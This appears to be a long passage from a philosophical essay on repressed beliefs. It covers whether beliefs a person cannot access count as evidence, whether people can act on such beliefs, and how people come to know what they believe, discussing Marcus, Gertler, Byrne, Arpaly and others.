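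Malmgren also asks why, as Smithies holds, merely having a belief should give someone a reason to think they have it. She is disposed to fall over if someone shoots her in the head, but that doesn't give her a reason to believe she has this disposition. The objection is easy to answer for an ordinary belief, because people can consider whether something is true and notice what they judge. Dana can't do this for her belief about the theft, so the objection is especially hard to answer if Smithies counts masked dispositions.

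### What it takes to have evidence

Other philosophers ask when stored information counts as part of a person's evidence. Evidentialists, including Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, hold that a belief is justified if and only if it fits the believer's evidence at the time. According to *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession* (Perrine, 2018), Feldman counts information stored in a person's mind as evidence only if it is both epistemically acceptable and available. He says little about acceptability, but holds that information is available only while the person is thinking of it.

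Feldman's account favours Dana, because she is thinking of the repaid loans and the awkward truths, and her judgement fits them. But the account is very restrictive. Perrine knows that he is a brother even in a dreamless sleep, when he isn't thinking of anything that supports it. On Feldman's account he would have no evidence for it then, so an evidentialist would have to say that his belief wasn't justified.

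The philosopher Kevin McCain thinks that counting everything in memory as evidence is too permissive. He imagines Sara, a woman in her thirties with a deeply stored memory that it rained on the third of March when she was three. She could recall it only after years of training and therapy, which she hasn't had. McCain thinks it is implausible that she is already justified in believing that it rained that day.

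Sara's case is similar to Dana's, with two differences. Sara doesn't seem to have any belief about the weather that day, whereas Dana, by stipulation, still believes that Paul stole. Dana's memory is also hard to access because she avoids it. If avoiding a memory is enough to stop it from being evidence, people can make their other beliefs better justified by avoiding memories that count against them.

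McCain proposes that stored information is available if the person is disposed to bring it to mind when reflecting on the question it bears on. Perrine objects with the example of Ray, a racist psychologist whose own sound studies support one of his conclusions. When Ray thinks about the conclusion, only his prejudices come to mind, but he could summarise the studies if someone asked. The studies seem to be part of his evidence, although he isn't disposed to think of them. Perrine therefore considers replacing the disposition with an ability to bring the information to mind.

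Hal is a problem for that version because his attention span is too short for reflection. He knows that his sister lives in Nashville and remembers his visits when someone asks where she lives. To include him, Perrine considers requiring only that a person could recall the information if something directed their attention to the question.

Perrine thinks both versions exclude Sara's memory, because she is unable to recall it. Marcus would presumably disagree, since he thinks that needing a therapist's help doesn't show that someone lacks an ability. If he is right, Sara and Dana are both able to recall their memories, and Dana's memory counts against her judgement. An evidentialist who wants to avoid this result has to say how much help someone can need and still count as able to recall a memory.

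Perrine rejects even the version that includes Hal, because some knowledge seems to have no further evidence behind it. Suppose a birdwatcher identifies a male goldfinch where goldfinches don't normally live, then takes a nap. While he sleeps, he still knows that he saw one, but he may have no other belief or experience that supports it. Dana's belief that Paul stole could be similar, since she saw him do it and may have nothing else stored that supports the belief. It might still be knowledge, and if so, it shouldn't be assessed by looking for evidence behind it.

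Some philosophers who take reasons to be facts explain what it is to possess a reason in terms of knowledge. *Possessing Reasons* (Silva 2020) describes one group, including Timothy Williamson and Clayton Littlejohn, who hold that a person possesses a fact as a reason only if they know it. Lord requires only that the person be in a position to know it. Silva requires that the person be in a position to be aware of it. By his definition, being aware of a truth means representing it non-accidentally, whether or not one believes it.

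A case of inattention suggests that requiring knowledge may be too strict. A guest absorbed in conversation looks straight at a rug with more blue squares than squares of any other colour. He forms no beliefs about the colours, but he seems to have all he needs to notice that blue is the most common. Lord can explain this because, on his definition, the guest fails to know the facts about the rug only for "personal" reasons, meaning that he hasn't formed the relevant beliefs in the right way.

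These accounts may be less favourable to Dana than Feldman's. Paul did steal, Dana saw it happen, and by stipulation she still believes it. If repression doesn't prevent her from knowing it, she meets even Williamson's requirement. Silva adds that possessing a fact as a reason may also involve being able to use it, and it is much more doubtful that Dana can.

### Stored beliefs and forgotten evidence

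Most of what people justifiably believe isn't on their minds, so any theory of justification has to explain how beliefs can be justified while they are merely stored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* calls this the problem of stored beliefs. It is especially difficult for internalists, who hold that a person's justification depends only on their mental life. (Frise's argument that people don't store beliefs at all would remove the problem, but only if beliefs are stored representations.)

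Conee and Feldman later offered an answer based on dispositions. According to *Internalism and the Problem of Stored Beliefs* (Frise 2016), they hold that a disposition to recollect something gives a person justification to believe it, unless there is a stronger reason against it. They attribute this disposition to anyone who has learned something and not forgotten it. If repression isn't forgetting, Dana has the disposition and therefore has justification to believe that Paul stole. On Feldman's earlier view, by contrast, her memory wasn't available as evidence at all.

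Frise objects that Conee and Feldman's view gives people too much justification. Psychological research suggests that people forget very little of what enters long-term memory, although they can't always reach it directly. The view would therefore imply that people have justification to believe a huge number of things they couldn't recall if asked, perhaps including the weather on a day thirty years ago.

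They could try to distinguish being disposed to recall something from being disposed to recall it only in special circumstances. Frise uses this distinction to defend them against an example from Matthew McGrath. A man has forgotten his childhood phone number, but would seem to remember it if someone read out the right number and asked whether it was his. Frise says it doesn't follow that the man is already disposed to recall the number before anyone asks.

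The distinction may not help with Dana's case. The man with the phone number needs a question that contains the answer, whereas Dana may only need the thought of the theft to become bearable. If so, she already has the disposition, and it is only masked. But if she would "remember" the theft only after a therapist described it to her, she is more like the man with the phone number.

Dana might also remember parts of the event. Frise describes a man called Buster who isn't disposed to recall that he took the bus today, but is disposed to recall the smoker beside him, the drone of the engine and the trees going past. Frise thinks these dispositions justify Buster in believing that he took the bus. Similarly, Dana might be able to picture Paul with his hand in the open till and then putting something in his pocket, without ever thinking of it as theft. She would then have some justification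 to suspect him even if she couldn't access the belief itself.

A related problem concerns beliefs whose original evidence the believer has forgotten. In an example that Perrine discusses, Sally and Sid both believe that broccoli is good for them. Sally read it in a *New York Times* science article and Sid read it in the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, but both have forgotten where they read it. Many people find it intuitive that Sally's belief is still justified and Sid's still isn't, although neither can now produce any evidence.

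Preservationists explain the difference by saying that memory preserves the justification a belief had when it entered memory. Some also use the name for the separate claim that memory can't create justification. On the first view, access doesn't matter. Dana justifiably believed that Paul stole when she saw him do it, so if memory has kept the belief, it has kept the justification too. This is perhaps the clearest support for the idea that an inaccessible belief can count against her judgement, but it depends entirely on the belief having survived.

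Suppose instead that Dana has completely forgotten the theft. The encyclopedia reports a dispute about whether people can gain justification by forgetting a reason for doubt. Feldman, Conee, McGrath and others think they can, because once the reason for doubt is gone, a person may have only reasons to believe, and giving up the belief would seem arbitrary. Others reply, in Alexander Jackson's phrase, "garbage in, garbage out". On their view, if it was unreasonable for Dana to keep thinking Paul honest just after she saw him steal, forgetting the theft doesn't make it reasonable.

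That reply works best if she has thought him honest all along. If she gave up the belief on the day of the theft and formed a new one years later, based on repaid loans, the new belief doesn't have the old one's fault. If she really has forgotten the theft, it is hard to see what else she should believe about him.

Repression makes Dana's position worse in one way, because the reason for doubt is still stored in her mind. An internalist who considers only what is in a person's mind now can therefore treat her differently from someone who has completely forgotten a theft. An internalist who also requires that the person can access it can't easily do so, since neither woman can bring the theft to mind. We can criticise how Dana lost access to her evidence and still think she is now making reasonable use of what she has left, though it may seem wrong that she should benefit from having pushed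 the memory away.

### Toribio on implicit bias

An implicit bias that a person cannot access still seems able to make their beliefs less justified. Katherine Puddifoot (2016) imagines a juror, Jones, who finds the evidence against a Black defendant convincing. In one version of the case, Jones is unbiased. In another, the same evidence convinces him only because he has an implicit bias against Black men. His belief seems less justified in the second version, even though he cannot access the bias. Puddifoot concludes that accessibilism, the view that only consciously accessible factors affect justification, is false.

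Toribio replies in *Accessibility, implicit bias, and epistemic justification* that people are often aware of the *content* of their biases. In a study by Jason Nier (2005), some participants believed that the experimenters could tell whether they reported their racial attitudes accurately. Their reports matched an indirect measure of their attitudes more closely than other participants' reports did, which suggests that reluctance to admit a bias explains part of the usual mismatch. According to Toribio, people are generally unaware of a bias's *impact* on their thinking. Puddifoot's argument can be restated in terms of impact, so this reply doesn't defeat it.

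Toribio also notes that Jones has the same evidence in both versions, so he may have justification to believe that the defendant is guilty in both. His only mistake in the second may be how he arrives at the belief. Accessibilism is a view about what people have justification to believe, so the original example doesn't quite test it. She thinks one could adjust the example to avoid this problem, and then considers two ways an accessibilist might respond.

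One response uses an example from John Gibbons. A man believes he will have a cream cheese omelette for breakfast, but he has overlooked a note on the fridge saying that there is no cream cheese. His household often leaves such notes, so he should have checked, and Gibbons thinks his belief isn't justified. It would be justified if someone had absent-mindedly put the note in her pocket. An accessibilist could say that the influence of racism on people's thinking is as easy to know about as the note on the fridge, and that Jones should have allowed for it. The other response is that Jones should have reflected on the fact that biases usually work unnoticed, which he can know even if he can't notice his own.

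Toribio concludes that neither response succeeds. Both expect ordinary jurors to know what academics know about bias, and both depend on what information is available in a particular society, whereas accessibilism is supposed to hold in every possible case. But she thinks the intuition about Jones has the same weakness. His belief seems unjustified to philosophers partly because they know how bias works. If Jones has no way of knowing this, he hasn't neglected any duty, and he has justification to believe what his evidence supports. A better-informed juror who ignored the danger of bias would have neglected a duty.

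Toribio's conclusion preserves accessibilism but makes justification depend on how much a person is in a position to know about bias. Two equally biased jurors could reach the same verdict from the same evidence, and only the better-informed one would lack justification. This result is odd if we care mainly about which verdicts to trust, but less odd if justification depends on whether people have done their epistemic duty.

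For Dana, the theft itself is more like the note in the pocket, because no ordinary check would reveal it. But it is common knowledge that people judge their friends leniently, and she should allow for this when the neighbour asks about lending Paul money. That gives her a reason to be less confident, though not a reason to believe that he stole.

Whether her judgement is justified also depends on how repression has affected the rest of her thinking. If it has hidden only the theft and she weighs everything else fairly, her judgement is reasonable given all that she can bring to mind. It seems harsh to call it unjustified because of a memory that she couldn't have recovered through honest reflection. The preservationists could still say that she has justification to believe that Paul stole, and so could Smithies if he counts masked dispositions, but she couldn't have used that justification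 when the neighbour asked.

Suppose repression also makes Dana explain away evidence she can recall. Another volunteer once complained that money went missing on Paul's shifts, and Dana dismissed it as spite without thinking it over. She can remember the complaint, so even a strict accessibilist can count it against her judgement. If she would have called Paul honest regardless of what the loans and the complaint suggested, her judgement is no better based than that of the juror who dislikes the defendant's face.

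## Whether a person can reason or act from a repressed belief

In an example from Marcus, a father finds more money missing from his wallet. Nobody else had the opportunity to take it, and money doesn't disappear on its own, so he infers that his troubled son is stealing again. Marcus says that if the father found this idea too painful to entertain and repressed it, he wouldn't make the inference, even with the same evidence.

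A person can also repress a belief after forming it. Suppose the father does conclude that his son is stealing, but represses the belief over the following months. He now locks his wallet in a drawer whenever his son is at home. When his wife asks why, he sincerely says that he is only tidying his desk. The theft may be his motivating reason, the consideration on which he acts. Or his belief about the theft may merely cause him to lock the wallet away, as a bad night's sleep might cause him to snap at his wife.

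### Beliefs together in mind

In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts an argument's premises and accepts that they imply its conclusion, but still won't accept the conclusion. This makes drawing a conclusion look like a further act that someone could always decline. Marcus thinks this is wrong when the premises are "together in mind". If the father clearly sees at the same time that the money is gone and that only his son could have taken it, he has no further decision to make, because in believing both he already believes that his son took it.

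A person can hold several beliefs without having them all in mind together. According to Marcus, the beliefs that someone has in mind are the ones they are ready to state as their own. So after the father represses his belief that his son steals, the same obstacle stops him from stating that belief and from concluding that he ought to talk to his son about the stealing.

This also explains how someone can hold contradictory beliefs. The father may believe that his son steals and also that his son has reformed, as long as he doesn't have both in mind at once. If he did, he would have to give one of them up.

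### The bicycle and the button

A fact can't be someone's reason for acting if they have no grasp of it at all. Marcus's argument that people know what they believe uses a stronger version of this principle, that a person must know a fact to be able to act on it. He considers the objection that knowledge might be necessary only for the *unmasked* ability, so that someone who didn't know a fact could still have a masked ability to act on it, one that something prevents them from exercising. Marcus replies that if knowing a fact is what makes it available as a reason, it is hard to see what having the ability without the knowledge would amount to.

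Shaw compares this reply to the bad argument that a woman loses the ability to ride a bicycle when she forgets it is in the shed, because she can't intentionally ride it without some awareness of it. She won't ride it while she has forgotten it, but she still has the ability. Perhaps people who lose awareness of a fact similarly keep the ability to act on it.

Marcus answers that riding a bicycle is a skill, and that a skill doesn't commit anyone to a view of what is worth doing. A doctor can use the same skill to heal or to harm. But to act on a fact, a person must see it as favouring the action. He sets out the argument in three steps:

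1. The ability to act on a fact requires representing it as supporting the action.
2. Representing it as supporting the action requires representing it as true.
3. The ability to act on a fact therefore requires knowing or believing it.

He illustrates this with a man who wants rain but doesn't know that the button in front of him would produce it. The man can press the button, but he can't press it *because* it will make it rain.

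The first step is plausible as a claim about acting, but less plausible as a claim about being able to act. The man would press the button as soon as someone told him what it did. We could say that he is already able to act on the fact and lacks only information, as a surgeon alone in a field lacks only nurses and equipment. Marcus has to treat information differently from equipment. He could say that the surgeon already has his skill, whereas nothing in the man's mind yet connects the button with rain. That distinction is reasonable, but it implies that someone who needs to be told something lacks the ability, while someone who needs a therapist still has it.

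The second step is true only if the person thinks that the fact *does* support the action. The man could think that the button *would* be worth pressing if it made rain, without believing that it does. He might also think that it probably makes rain and press it for that reason. Marcus answers that his reason would then be the likelihood of rain, not the fact that the button makes rain.

Marcus acknowledges that his conclusion is weaker than his starting principle, because it requires knowledge *or* belief. He thinks this is enough to answer Shaw, whose objection applies equally to both. But to show that people know what they believe, he still needs his separate argument that avowals express knowledge and that this knowledge can't be broken down into a belief plus evidence.

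The weaker conclusion is enough for the father's case. Unlike the man with the button, he believes the relevant fact, so the three steps don't rule out his acting on it. They also don't settle whether he can see the theft as a reason for locking the drawer while he is unable to think about it.

### The man who finishes his brother's sentences

Marcus, in *Reconciling Practical Knowledge with Self-Deception*, argues that people can pursue an aim they have repressed. The man who finishes his younger brother's sentences to undermine him sincerely says that he is only being helpful. Marcus points out that the following three claims can't all be true:

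- Nobody can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it.
- The man is undermining his brother intentionally.
- The man doesn't know that he is undermining his brother.

Marcus takes the first claim from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe and rejects the third. He thinks the man knows his aim, but the pain of acknowledging it keeps him from using his ability to say what it is.

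Marcus also suggests how this could have come about. The man once finished his brother's sentence simply to help, noticed that his brother looked humiliated, and enjoyed it. He then tried to repeat the experience while telling himself that he was still just helping. That explanation was once true, and it still guides what he does from moment to moment. He concentrates on completing the sentence and being useful, so he never has to think about the harm.

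Marcus's other example gives an observer more evidence. Gil and his wife Maya hire a landscaper, Johnny. When Gil notices that Maya and Johnny have become friends, he declares that paying a landscaper is foolish, lets Johnny go and does the work himself, slowly and badly. He gives up the work when he hears that Johnny has left landscaping to manage the garden centre at a nearby shop. Gil has never been known to volunteer for errands, but he now keeps offering to go to that shop for Maya. The offers stop after Johnny moves to Miami. Gil sincerely denies that he was trying to keep them apart. He says that he wanted a hobby and that Maya had complained he never helped with the shopping.

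Marcus argues that someone does one thing *in order to* do another only if they take the first to be a means to the second and do it for that reason. Gil drops each activity when it can no longer keep Maya and Johnny apart, which makes sense if he understands that he is trying to keep them apart.

On a rival reading, jealousy helps cause what Gil does, but keeping Maya and Johnny apart is not his reason for doing it. He feels uneasy when Maya is likely to see Johnny, and the unease makes gardening seem like a good hobby and shopping seem like no trouble. Once Johnny has moved away, the unease goes and the errands lose their appeal. Gil acts throughout on the reasons he gives, and jealousy explains only why they appealed to him when they did.

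Marcus rejects the idea that someone could keep adjusting his behaviour to suit an aim while being no more aware of that aim than of an accidental side effect. He uses this point against accounts like Mele's, on which self-deceived people need not believe the unwelcome truth. A husband might drift into believing that his wife is faithful, but Marcus doesn't think he could be that unaware of what he himself is doing.

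But a series of well-adjusted steps doesn't always require a plan. A man who feels uneasy in lifts might take the stairs for exercise, rent a ground-floor flat for its garden and turn down a job on the thirtieth floor because of the commute. Each choice keeps him out of lifts, though he may never have aimed to avoid them. Marcus himself says that his argument is an inference to the best explanation but doesn't consider competing explanations. He adds that it is neutral on whether people must know their aims or only believe that they have them.

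More elaborate behaviour would favour Marcus's reading. If Gil secretly rang the garden centre to find out when Johnny was working, and offered to run errands only on those days, unease alone would hardly explain it. But it would then be much harder to believe that Gil wasn't lying to Maya. The best evidence that someone has an aim also tends to be evidence that they are aware of it, so an observer will rarely have good evidence that someone has a repressed aim.

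Even if Marcus is right about Gil, the argument may not extend to every repressed belief. He says that people's ongoing intentional activity anchors them to the truth about what they are doing. The man who believes that his childhood was miserable has no such anchor, because his belief isn't about anything he is now doing. In the paper on self-deception, Marcus admits that he has no argument for extending the account to beliefs about one's own beliefs, but he does extend it to them in his later reply to Shaw.

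### Using a belief that isn't available

Marcus seems to say two incompatible things about whether a person can reason from a repressed belief. In his summary of his book, he writes that a person who represses a painful truth can no longer use that belief in reasoning. But in answering Leite, he says that reasoning "really does proceed" from a repressed belief, even though the person sincerely denies it. He says that Leite's patient, who believes that she is worthless and unlovable, interprets how other people treat her as the way people treat someone worthless. If her husband brought her flowers, for instance, she might conclude that he felt guilty about something.

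Both statements could be true if repression limits where a person can use a belief but doesn't make it useless. Marcus's discussion of how someone can hold contradictory beliefs gives this idea some support. He quotes Donald Davidson's remark that a "metaphorical wall" separates beliefs that couldn't survive being conscious together. Such a wall need not cut either belief off from everything else. The father's belief that his son steals might combine with his belief that the drawer has a good lock, but not with his belief that his son has reformed. It might also fail to combine with the belief that parents should confront a child who steals, because the conclusion would force him to think about the theft.

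This explains how a repressed belief could influence some of a person's conclusions and not others, but it is harder to reconcile with Marcus's account of inference. In the same replies, he says that inference involves seeing that the conclusion must be true, and that this depends on having all the relevant beliefs in mind. The patient doesn't have her belief in mind when she thinks about the flowers, so by this standard she can't be inferring anything from it.

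One possible solution is that the person did the reasoning before repressing the belief. On Marcus's account, the man who finishes his brother's sentences must at some point have consciously connected this with undermining his brother, and he may have been acting on that conclusion ever since. The same could be true of the father if he decided to lock up his wallet while he could still bear to think about why. This solution doesn't work as well for Gil, who had to find a new way of keeping Maya from Johnny when Johnny changed jobs, and it doesn't work for the patient, who has to interpret flowers she has never seen before.

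Marcus could instead accept a less demanding kind of reasoning, in which someone relies on a premise without being conscious that it is true. He would then need his distinction between endorsing a premise and merely reasoning *as if* it were true, as people with implicit biases do. But the patient keeps distrusting her husband's kindness even after she recognises that her belief about herself is false, which looks at least as much like a habit of interpretation as like endorsement.

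### Reasons that people don't recognise as theirs

Acting for a reason can't always require deliberating first. People also deliberate for reasons, so if they had to deliberate before doing anything for a reason, they could never start. It doesn't follow that people can act for reasons they are unable to acknowledge, but some philosophers think they can.

Matthews (2005), in *Unconscious Reasons*, argues that the idea of unconscious reasons is puzzling only to those who equate the mind with consciousness. In daily life, he says, people easily understand that someone can have reasons they don't know about. He therefore treats whether behaviour is rational and whether it is conscious as separate questions. But ordinary talk is weak evidence here, because people also use "reason" to mean a cause. In "The reason he's so irritable is that he skipped lunch", the missed lunch causes his irritability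 but isn't a consideration he is acting on.

Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, defends a similar view with the example of Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has learned that helping a slave escape is stealing, and he never thinks to question it. He resolves to turn Jim in but finds that he can't, and he blames this on weakness. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett interprets Huck as acting from mere sympathy. Arpaly thinks Huck has been noticing for weeks, without reflecting on it, that Jim is a person much like himself. He even surprises himself by apologising to Jim. If he can't betray Jim *because* Jim is a person, she thinks, he acts for a good moral reason, even though he doesn't know that it is a good reason or that he is acting on it.

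Arpaly doesn't count every helpful impulse as a response to a reason. If Huck were moved by a primitive mechanism, like people's fondness for animals with big eyes, he wouldn't be acting for a reason. But she also rejects the traditional division of people into a reasoning part and a mass of feelings and instincts. This weakens the rival reading of Gil, which assumes that he isn't acting on a reason if unease is driving him. His unease depends on where Johnny is and whether Maya is likely to meet him. On a view like Arpaly's, Gil's unease might be his way of responding to those facts.

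In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton doubts that people are ever much like Arpaly's Huck. He uses "moral blindsight" for acting on a moral reason while being quite unaware of doing so, and thinks philosophers have failed to find realistic cases of it. As he reads the novel, Huck is caught between his conscience and a feeling that even Huck can recognise as moral. Twain had known such conflicts himself. At ten, he saw a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at him. He believed the man had a right to do it, yet it seemed "somehow wrong" for reasons he couldn't have explained.

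Arpaly has replied that her argument doesn't depend on whether she reads Twain correctly. Holton answers that an invented case tells us little about moral psychology unless real people could be like that. His objection also applies to Gil and the man with the younger brother, because Marcus stipulates their hidden aims. If Holton's doubts also apply to nonmoral motives, the father probably has some inkling of why he locks the drawer, as the young Twain had an inkling that the killing was wrong.

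Two other criticisms of Arpaly bear less directly on repression. *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007) objects that she confuses responding to reasons unknowingly with having an incomplete and provisional commitment to principles. Sliwa (2016) argues that an action has moral worth only if the person is motivated partly by knowing that it is right. This is a condition for moral credit, so someone could accept it and still agree that Huck acted for a reason.

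Huck has never formed the thought that would justify what he does, whereas the father formed his and repressed it. Arpaly's account could cover both, because it requires only that a person respond to the consideration. Marcus's account covers only people who know what they are doing, so it fits the father better.

### What the father's explanation leaves out

The table applies three of these views to the father with the locked drawer.

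| | Is the theft his reason for locking the drawer? | Can he use the belief in reasoning? | Is "I'm only tidying" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Yes, and he knows it | In some matters, but not openly | No |
| The belief as a mere cause | No | No, though it can affect which conclusions appeal to him | Yes, but it omits the main cause |
| Arpaly | Yes, if he is responding to the theft | Not when he deliberates | No |

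The views also differ over what the father could say later, once he can bear to think about his son. Marcus says that we look to people in this position to recognise what they were doing, not just to agree with us about the evidence. If he is right, the father could tell his wife that he knew all along why he was locking the drawer. On Arpaly's view, he need never have known his reason, and he might have to work it out as his wife would, by noticing that he locked the drawer only when their son was at home. If the belief was merely a cause, he would have no forgotten reason to recognise. He could still say "I knew all along" and mean it, because the explanation would fit his behaviour and he now knows that his son was stealing.

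## How people find out what they believe, and what each method misses

Suppose the father who locks his wallet in a drawer wants to know whether he believes his son is stealing. He could think about his son and see what conclusion he reaches. He could notice that he locks the drawer only when his son is at home, and ask himself what would explain that. Or he could ask his wife, who has watched him do it for months. Thinking about his son is the method least likely to uncover a belief he has repressed, though it is the one he would most naturally try first.

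### Looking at the world instead of oneself

The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out in 1982 that people can answer questions about their beliefs without thinking about themselves. If someone asked whether he thought there would be a third world war, he would have to consider the same facts as if they had asked whether there *would* be one. He might think about alliances and missile stockpiles, conclude that war is coming, and say that he believes so. Philosophers call this the transparency method because, as Gertler explains, people look through the belief to whatever it is about.

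Gertler thinks Evans put the point too strongly, because people can also find out what they believe in other ways. For example, a woman may be justified in thinking she believes a world war is coming just because she remembers sincerely telling a friend that morning that she feared one. But people rarely need such evidence.

Richard Moran thinks the method reflects what a belief is. In a passage that Gertler quotes, he describes awareness of one's own belief as awareness of a commitment to its truth. A woman who says she believes the bridge is closed has taken a position on the bridge. If someone shows her cars crossing it, she has to defend her position or give it up. Reporting her height doesn't commit her in this way. On Moran's view, someone who couldn't learn her beliefs by considering their subject matter would be estranged from herself and less than fully rational. He holds that people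 have authority about their own beliefs mainly because it is up to them to make up their minds, not because they have an especially good view of what is in them.

The philosopher Alex Byrne gives the method a simpler basis in his half of *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011), treating it as an inference from the premise "p" to the conclusion "I believe that p". He admits that this looks like terrible reasoning, since no one believes everything that is true. But a person has to believe a premise to infer something from it, so anyone who draws this inference reaches a true conclusion. This holds even if the premise is false and the person has no good reason to accept it. Someone who expects to meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller said so can correctly infer that she believes she will meet one.

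Byrne uses this inference to explain two features of self-knowledge. People are more reliable about their own beliefs than about other people's because drawing the inference guarantees that its conclusion is true. They also have a way of learning about their own beliefs that doesn't work for other people's, since inferring that someone else believes whatever is true would often give the wrong answer. The explanation requires no special inner sense. Byrne thinks people mostly form beliefs about their own beliefs this way. He sees no compelling objection to the inference, but he doesn't claim to have proved that it gives people knowledge.

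The man in Marcus's example can follow this method correctly and still miss his repressed belief that his childhood was miserable. He asks himself whether it was miserable, remembers a seaside holiday and a birthday party, and judges that it was happy. He then says that he believes it was happy and doesn't believe it was miserable. Byrne's argument supports only the first of these claims, because it shows that he must believe the premise he reasons from, but not that he has no contrary belief.

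Even that is open to dispute. *El autoconocimiento de las creencias* (Vidal, 2019) argues against Byrne with a case of self-deception in which someone deliberates and comes to believe that she believes something, without coming to believe it. Marcus's painter William seems to be in this position when he tells his friends that the galleries admire him. If Marcus's man who says he believes his childhood was happy is in the same position, that statement about his belief is also false.

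In *Transparency and Doxastic Self-Knowledge*, Gwynne (2019) thinks that judging is a mental action people are aware of performing, and that they infer "I believe that p" from "I judge that p". On this account, Marcus's man can know what he judges, and may go wrong only when he infers what he believes from it.

### A new judgement or an old belief

Gertler's main objection to the transparency method is that it can create the belief a person then reports. Someone with no opinion about the weather hears the question "Do you believe that it's raining?", looks out of the window, sees rain and says yes. Her answer is true by the time she gives it, but she had no such belief when she heard the question. Gertler compares this to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them.

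The philosophers Nishi Shah and David Velleman say that "Do I believe that p?" can mean "Do I already believe it?" or "Do I believe it now that I am answering the question?", a distinction Sorgiovanni discusses in *The Role of Memory in Agential Self-Knowledge*. They say a person can find out what she already believes by asking herself whether p is true and noticing what she is spontaneously inclined to answer. She mustn't reason about it, because reasoning might change the belief she is trying to detect.

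Someone trying to find out what she believes could also limit herself to information she already has. Most adults have never considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but they can say at once that there aren't. Gertler accepts that their answer usually reveals a view they held implicitly, but she argues that they reach it by looking inward at what they have stored, not outward at the world. She compares this to a diner whose companion asks whether he can see, in the mirror, who is sitting behind him. If he turned round, he would find out who it was, but not whether he could see them in the mirror. This part of the objection is largely about whether the method should be called transparent, so it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

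In other cases the answer itself is wrong or incomplete. Gertler describes Nick, who grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck unless one immediately drops a pinch over one's shoulder. He now regards this as superstition, but whenever he spills salt he feels a sense of doom and reaches for a pinch. If someone asks whether he believes that spilling salt is unlucky, he considers the evidence and says no. Gertler thinks he does believe it, because this best explains what he does, though he may also believe that spilling salt is harmless. Gendler and Marcus wouldn't count Nick's reaction as a belief.

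In an example from Gertler, Lucy has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder, and her evidence as a whole supports this. Someone asks her about the future when she is worried about money. Schroeder's poor prospects come to mind, and she answers that she doubts they will ever marry. Gertler bases the example loosely on research by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft (1993), who noted that people explaining their feelings about a partner tend to give reasons that are easy to think of and put into words. They often then change their attitude to fit those reasons.

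Something similar could easily happen to Marcus's man. The holiday and the birthday party come to mind because remembering them doesn't hurt. If a friend urged him to think hard about his childhood and give his reasons for believing it was happy, he might end up more convinced.

Byrne replies that he never proposed that people could discover their earlier beliefs by examining the evidence later. This is a fair answer about the woman at the window, but it doesn't address Marcus's man, who believes that his childhood was miserable while he denies believing it.

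People often answer questions about what they believe by remembering, without making up their minds again. Byrne, for example, knows that he believes Barack Obama was born in Hawaii because he recalls that Obama was born there. Moran argues, in answer to Shah and Velleman, that someone who says "Madrid" when asked what she believes the capital of Spain is expresses a belief only if she takes the answer to be true, and isn't just saying a word that the question prompted. Sorgiovanni agrees, but adds that she needn't go back over her reasons, which she may have forgotten.

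Remembering can reveal an old belief only if memory preserves the person's commitment to a claim as well as its content. Sorgiovanni argues that it does, so that to remember something is normally to accept it already. If memory preserved only the content, remembering would be like listening to a witness, in that a claim would come to mind and the person would then decide whether to accept it. She would form the belief afresh each time, and Gertler's objection would still apply. Suppose a student learned from her physics teacher that sound travels at 343 metres per second, and now recalls the figure without thinking of the teacher. It seems natural to say that she still believes it because the teacher told her. If remembering were like listening to a witness, her reason would now be that the figure had come to mind. She would have changed her reason without finding any better evidence, which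 a rational person wouldn't do.

The argument that memory preserves a commitment is mainly about how a rational person's reasons should carry over from one time to another. Frise's case against stored beliefs is based on how memory actually works. If he is right that people who recall beer in the fridge have to work out whether they saw it or only imagined it, memory may not preserve the commitment at all.

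Even if Sorgiovanni is right, remembering can reveal a standing belief only to someone who remembers. Marcus's man tries to recall his childhood, remembers a birthday party, and has no reason to think that anything is missing, so the method gives him only his present judgement. If the repression lifts, the same method will work. He will ask himself whether his childhood was miserable, remember that it was, and say so.

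### Working it out from one's own reactions

Nick can also discover his superstition by observing his own reactions. In Gertler's example, he pictures grains of salt falling to the floor, notices a feeling of foreboding and a strong urge to reach for a pinch, and concludes, "I guess I still believe that spilling salt brings bad luck." He interprets himself much as he might interpret a friend who behaved this way, without considering whether spilling salt does bring bad luck.

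Lawlor (2008), in *Knowing Beliefs, Seeking Causes*, argues that people infer their beliefs from their own reactions all the time. Her character Owen feels irritated after a conversation with an associate and doesn't know why. He replays the associate's posture and tone of voice, and realises that he believes the man was dismissive. Part of his evidence is the associate's manner, which really was dismissive. But Owen also relies on his own irritation, and on the fact that the same moments keep coming back to him. He knows that believing he was dismissed would cause these reactions, so he infers the belief partly from them.

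The two kinds of evidence can conflict. Cora, in another of Lawlor's examples, has every reason to think blue-eyed people are as intelligent as brown-eyed people. If she considered only those reasons, she would say she believes it. But she reacts badly to blue-eyed people and tends to treat them as inferior, and Lawlor thinks these reactions show what she believes. Schwitzgebel might say Cora is in between believing it and not believing it, as he says of Juliet. On either view, the transparency method would lead her to think she is less prejudiced than she is.

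Lawlor's best argument for self-interpretation is that people most need to know their beliefs when they are being irrational, and theories that assume a rational believer can't help them then. A prejudiced person who thinks about what is reasonable may only come to believe that she believes the reasonable thing. Once she sees that her prejudice causes her reactions, she can ask whether she has any grounds for it, which is hard to do while she is unaware that it shapes how she sees the world.

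Lawlor limits her argument to everyday cases, such as realising that one thinks a colleague is aggressive, and sets aside the unconscious states that psychoanalysts investigate. But she regards the two as continuous, so we can try her method on Marcus's man. He might notice that he sleeps badly before family visits and that he got angry when a colleague praised strict parents, and then ask which belief would cause these reactions. It could be the belief that his childhood was miserable, or the belief that his parents disapprove of how he lives now. His reactions suggest that something about his family troubles him, but he can't work out from them exactly what he believes about it.

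He also needs to know roughly which beliefs cause which reactions, and everyday psychology isn't very reliable about this, as the shoppers who misexplained their choice of stockings showed. Repression makes the task harder. If Krickel's model is right, his attention may turn away from the feeling before he can identify it, leaving him without the evidence he needs.

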